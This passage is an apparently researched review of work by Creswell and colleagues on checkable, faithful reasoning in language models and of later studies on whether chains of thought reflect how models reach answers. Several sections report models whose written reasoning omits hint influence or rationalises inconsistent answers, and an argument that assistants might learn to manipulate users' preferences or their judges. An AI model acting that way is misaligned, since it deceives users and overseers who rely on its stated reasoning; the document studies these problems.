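Later researchers have continued to treat the effect as a live problem. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the comparison to arguments about obligation, and *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) studies the effect in models' internal representations. In 2026 it became the subject of a public contest, which *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes. Entrants had to classify 960 arguments as valid or invalid, and the organisers scored them by

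score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

The content effect measures how much believability affects a system's answers. The score equals the system's accuracy when the effect is 0 and is about 41% lower when it is 1. The organisers probably included this penalty because they expected some entries to be biased. This suggests that models newer than those Lampinen and colleagues tested probably still show the effect, though its size in the strongest models of 2026 is unclear.

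## Reasoning in steps that can be checked

In 2022 Creswell led two papers on a method that breaks a reasoning problem into small steps and controls what information a language model gets at each step. She wanted more correct answers and a written record that the answer actually depends on.

The usual method at the time was chain of thought, the prompting with worked examples that Shanahan described. It often improves accuracy, but the model has access to the question throughout, so it may not reach its answer through the steps it writes down. In *Selection-Inference*, Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins (2022) noted that chains of thought often contained mistakes even when the final answer was right. They also tested models from the Gopher family on 50 tasks and found that the models performed fairly well on single steps of logic but poorly when they had to link several together. On 38 multiple-choice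 logic tasks, the largest model averaged only 13.6% above chance.

### Selection-Inference

Selection-Inference uses a language model for two separate jobs. In one of the paper's examples, the question is "what colour is Greg?" The facts provided include that Brian is a lion, Brian is white and Greg is a lion, along with irrelevant facts about a frog and some swans.

The selection module receives five worked examples, the facts and the question. Creswell and her colleagues found that a model left to write freely at this point often made facts up, so they had it score the existing ones instead. For each fact f, the program computes

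score(f) = sum of log p(token | examples, facts, question, facts already chosen)

over the tokens in f. This measures how likely the model would be to write that fact next. The program takes the fact with the highest score, adds it to the prompt and repeats the process to choose another. In the example, it chooses "Brian is a lion" and "Brian is white".

The inference module is the same language model with a different prompt, which contains worked examples and the chosen facts but not the question. It writes that lions are often white, and the program adds this sentence to the facts. In the next round, the selection module can choose the new sentence along with "Greg is a lion", and the inference module writes that Greg is white. The program stops after a fixed number of rounds and takes the last inference as its answer.

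Because the inference module is never given the question, it can't go straight to an answer. Creswell and her colleagues call the resulting trace "causal", meaning that each step depends on the one before. The trace also shows how strong the argument is. In this example, the rule about lions is based on a single lion. In another, the facts described two white rhinos and a green one, and the system answered that a fourth rhino was green. A reader could see from the trace that the system had used only the green one.

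The team tested the method on ten tasks with a model of 7 billion parameters, and compared it with a model 40 times larger.

| System | Writes its own answer | Picks from given answers |
|---|---|---|
| 7B model, unaided | 2.94% | 57.31% |
| 7B model, chain of thought | 41.32% | – |
| 7B model, Selection-Inference | 58.75% | – |
| 280B model, unaided | 31.19% | 51.45% |
| 280B model, chain of thought | 44.03% | – |

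Much of the increase from 2.94% to 58.75% depends on the answer format, because a written answer had to match the expected one exactly. When the unaided 7B model chose from a list instead, it came within 1.5 points of Selection-Inference, although that test is easier because a guess can be right.

The lead over chain of thought has a similar weakness. Five of the ten tasks came from Proof Writer, a collection of artificial logic problems that ask whether a statement is true or false. Selection-Inference averaged 57.93% on these tasks, while chain of thought averaged only 15.73%, far below chance. The scoring rule counted a statement as true if Selection-Inference had derived it and as false otherwise, so a system that derived nothing useful would probably still have scored about 50%. Given the overall averages, Selection-Inference must have had little or no lead on the other five tasks, which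 came from a set of simple puzzles called bAbI, though it was the only system to score 100% on the bAbI deduction task. Its lead on Proof Writer also shrank as the problems required more steps.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task, raised the Proof Writer score to 78.95%. But one of the published traces from the fine-tuned system contains an invalid step. The selection module combined the rule "if Erin is smart and rough, then Erin is white" with the facts that Erin is green and rough, and the inference module concluded that Erin is white. Nothing in the problem establishes that Erin is smart. The conclusion is still true because, under another rule, all rough things are white, and the system went on to reach the right answer.

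### Faithful reasoning

Three months later, in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, Creswell and Shanahan (2022) defined terms that separate this kind of mistake from invented facts. A reasoning step is a pair ⟨s, i⟩, where s is the set of selected statements and i is the inference. A trace consists of a context C (the statements that come with the problem) and a sequence of steps.

- A trace is **connected** if every selected statement is either in C or is the inference from an earlier step.
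- A trace is **valid** if it is connected and, in every step, i follows logically from s.

Erin's trace is connected but not valid. Creswell and Shanahan call a system faithful if its underlying computation mirrors this definition of validity. Faithfulness in this sense concerns how the modules pass information to each other, but not what happens inside each network.

Their new system uses four copies of a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla, each fine-tuned for a different job. The selection model now outputs only labels, such as "sent 3", and the program copies in the matching sentences, which makes it very hard for that model to make up a fact. The inference model works as before.

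The third model, the halter, determines when to stop. After each inference, it checks whether the system can now answer the question. If not, the system tries another step, returning "Unknown" if it reaches a set limit. On multiple-choice questions, the halter picks the option closest to the final inference without being given the question again, so its choice has to depend on the trace.

The fourth model is a value function, which estimates the probability that the latest step is correct. Creswell and Shanahan trained it on good steps and on steps they had spoiled by swapping in a random statement. It guides a beam search, which develops several traces at once. If the program keeps three traces and tries five next steps for each, it has 15 candidates and keeps the three that the value function rates highest.

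This system scored 88.1% on ProofWriter, compared with 65.4% for a model trained to write a whole proof followed by an answer. The search was especially useful on long problems, raising accuracy from 38.4% to 63.4% on those that needed five steps.

The other test, EntailmentBankQA, consists of school science questions with the relevant facts attached. The system scored 83.2% on the basic version and 72.9% on a version with irrelevant facts mixed in. A less faithful system, which wrote its proofs freely but used the same kind of halter and search, scored 82.9% and 76.2%. Faithfulness brought no clear gain in accuracy and may have slightly reduced it on the harder version, but it improved the traces. The faithful system made up facts on 1% of the basic problems and 0% of the harder ones, compared with 18% and 40% for the other system.

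Creswell and Shanahan also tested whether the answers depended on the facts by giving each science question the facts from a different question. Without search, their system answered 9.4% correctly, compared with 30.0% and 23.0% for two baselines. They took this as a sign that the baselines were partly "cheating". But these questions usually have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The result mostly shows that their system, unlike the baselines, can decline to answer.

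A similar test on Proof Writer is more convincing. When Creswell and Shanahan removed the facts and left only the rules, the model that wrote a proof and then an answer lost 4.3 points, so it had hardly been using the facts. The faithful system lost 48.8 points and correctly returned "Unknown" on 69.7% of the problems.

Creswell and Shanahan acknowledge two main limits. Someone has to supply the relevant facts, which is unrealistic in most settings, and the system can't guarantee that any single inference is correct. Its traces are valid only if every inference is sound. That is a safe assumption on Proof Writer, where the inference model was right at least 99.9% of the time when it received a correct selection. It is much less safe for ordinary language. On the science questions, an automatic comparison with reference answers accepted only 64% of inferences, though it may have rejected some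 sound ones with unusual wording.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Creswell was the seventh of nine authors on *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, November 2022). The paper compared training that judges each step of a model's written reasoning with training that judges only the final answer. It used GSM8K, a collection of primary-school word problems, and a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters.

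In the simplest process-based method, the researchers trained the model to imitate solutions written by people. In the simplest outcome-based method, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the researchers retrained it on those that reached the right answer. They also built reward models, which score solutions. They trained an outcome reward model to predict from each step whether the solution would reach the right answer, and a process reward model on solutions in which people had marked the first serious mistake. A reward model could pick the best of 96 finished solutions, guide further training, or do both.

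| Training | Final choice made by | Wrong final answers | Wrong reasoning behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
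| Imitation, then outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Training on final answers alone produced almost as many right answers as imitation, and it needed only a few tokens of human-written data per problem instead of hundreds. But more of those right answers came from faulty reasoning. In one solution, the model calculates how many face masks a man uses in two days at six a day. It states that "there are 2 days in a day", then multiplies six by two and gets the correct answer, 12.

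The figures for wrong reasoning are rough, because they come from 200 problems per model and the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% in the top row would be 7.9% if an error counted only when both raters saw it, and 31.7% if one rater was enough. The small differences between the lowest scores are therefore meaningless, though the overall pattern is plausible.

Surprisingly, the outcome reward model's judgements matched human verdicts on the steps more often (85% of the time) than they matched the labels it was trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognising a good step was easier for the model than working out the answer. Training against this model cut the rate of wrong reasoning to 5.5% without any human labels on steps. They warned that these results might be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to the right answer.

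OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* lists the study first among its references. OpenAI was more optimistic about process supervision and suggested that it might be both more accurate and better aligned with human intentions if OpenAI's results held outside mathematics.

### The argument for safety and trust

Creswell consistently values traces in her papers because an answer alone doesn't show whether a model used the facts it was given or associations from its training data, which may be biased. Creswell and Shanahan argue that if the answer depends on the trace, users can find mistakes and decide whether to accept the conclusion. They also think the ability to return "Unknown" matters for safety wherever a wrong answer is worse than none. In the earlier paper, Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins mention law and medicine as possible uses, but say such a system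 would need careful evaluation first.

Uesato and colleagues also argue that an assistant trained to maximise its users' overall satisfaction might learn to push them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judge each action on its merits, a later change in users' preferences does not increase the assistant's reward, so training does not encourage the assistant to cause one. This argument is theoretical, and word problems can't test it. Because the paper has nine authors, it is also weaker evidence of Creswell's own views than the papers she led.

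The same study cautions that a written trace need not represent a model's internal reasoning, except in "strictly modular approaches", for which it cites Selection-Inference. A process reward model can make the written steps correct without making the answer depend on them.

### Do written steps produce the answer?

Later experiments support that caveat. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took problems that Google's small Gemma-2-9B model had solved, altered one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. On GSM8K, the dataset that Uesato and colleagues used, only 3.9% of the continuations ended in a wrong answer, and in 94.5% the model reached the right answer without mentioning the mistake. On a harder set of reasoning tasks, 40.9% ended in a wrong answer. The model still had access to the question and the earlier steps, so these silent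 repairs don't prove that it ignores its reasoning altogether. Selection-Inference prevents such repairs because its inference module receives only the selected facts.

Difficulty has a similar effect in larger models. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), Boppana, Ma and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS from the models' internal activity. On easier questions that mainly test recall, the classifiers could often identify the answer long before the written reasoning revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, the internal signal and the text developed more closely together, particularly in DeepSeek-R1. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to get the answer.

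Difficulty doesn't always have this effect. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) used artificial problems with all the facts in the prompt, much like Creswell's. At the point where a model stated an intermediate result, they replaced its internal activity with activity from a run that had a different result. If the model was using that step, its final answer should change in a predictable way. This happened for 76.9% of steps in Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, and 54.8% in a version less than half the size. In the smaller model, the rate fell from 68.4% on two-step problems to 29.7% on six-step ones. Models without a modular design can therefore depend heavily on their written steps, but not reliably.

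Other researchers have looked for influences that the written reasoning leaves out. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) added hints to multiple-choice questions for 12 reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged its influence in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. This test may be too strict, and *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint.

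Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, tested models without hints by asking pairs of questions, such as whether a river is south of a place and whether that place is south of the river. Some models systematically gave the same answer to both, with a plausible argument each time. The rate was about 13% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, but only 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. Low rates are encouraging, but a consistent model can still reach its answers in ways its written reasoning doesn't describe.

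### The success of outcome-based training

The most successful recent reasoning models do not use Creswell's modular design. Boppana and colleagues credit reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, with many of the latest advances. DeepSeek, for example, trained R1's reasoning largely by rewarding final answers that a program could check, without human labels on each step.

This fits one of Uesato and colleagues' findings, that rewarding final answers gets more of them right with little effort. They recommended it where success can be tested reliably and completely, which is often possible in mathematics and programming. Their other finding, that it leaves more correct answers resting on faulty reasoning, is harder to apply to newer models. DeepSeek-R1 did well on the paired questions. In Young's study, the models with the highest and lowest rates of acknowledging hints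 had both been trained with reinforcement learning, so knowing only that a model was trained this way is little help in predicting how openly it will reason.

None of these later studies repeated the 2022 comparison on a current model, changing only the type of feedback. They also provide little information about the tasks for which Uesato and colleagues thought process-based feedback mattered most, where the outcome is hard to check or where a model could score well by manipulating the person judging it.
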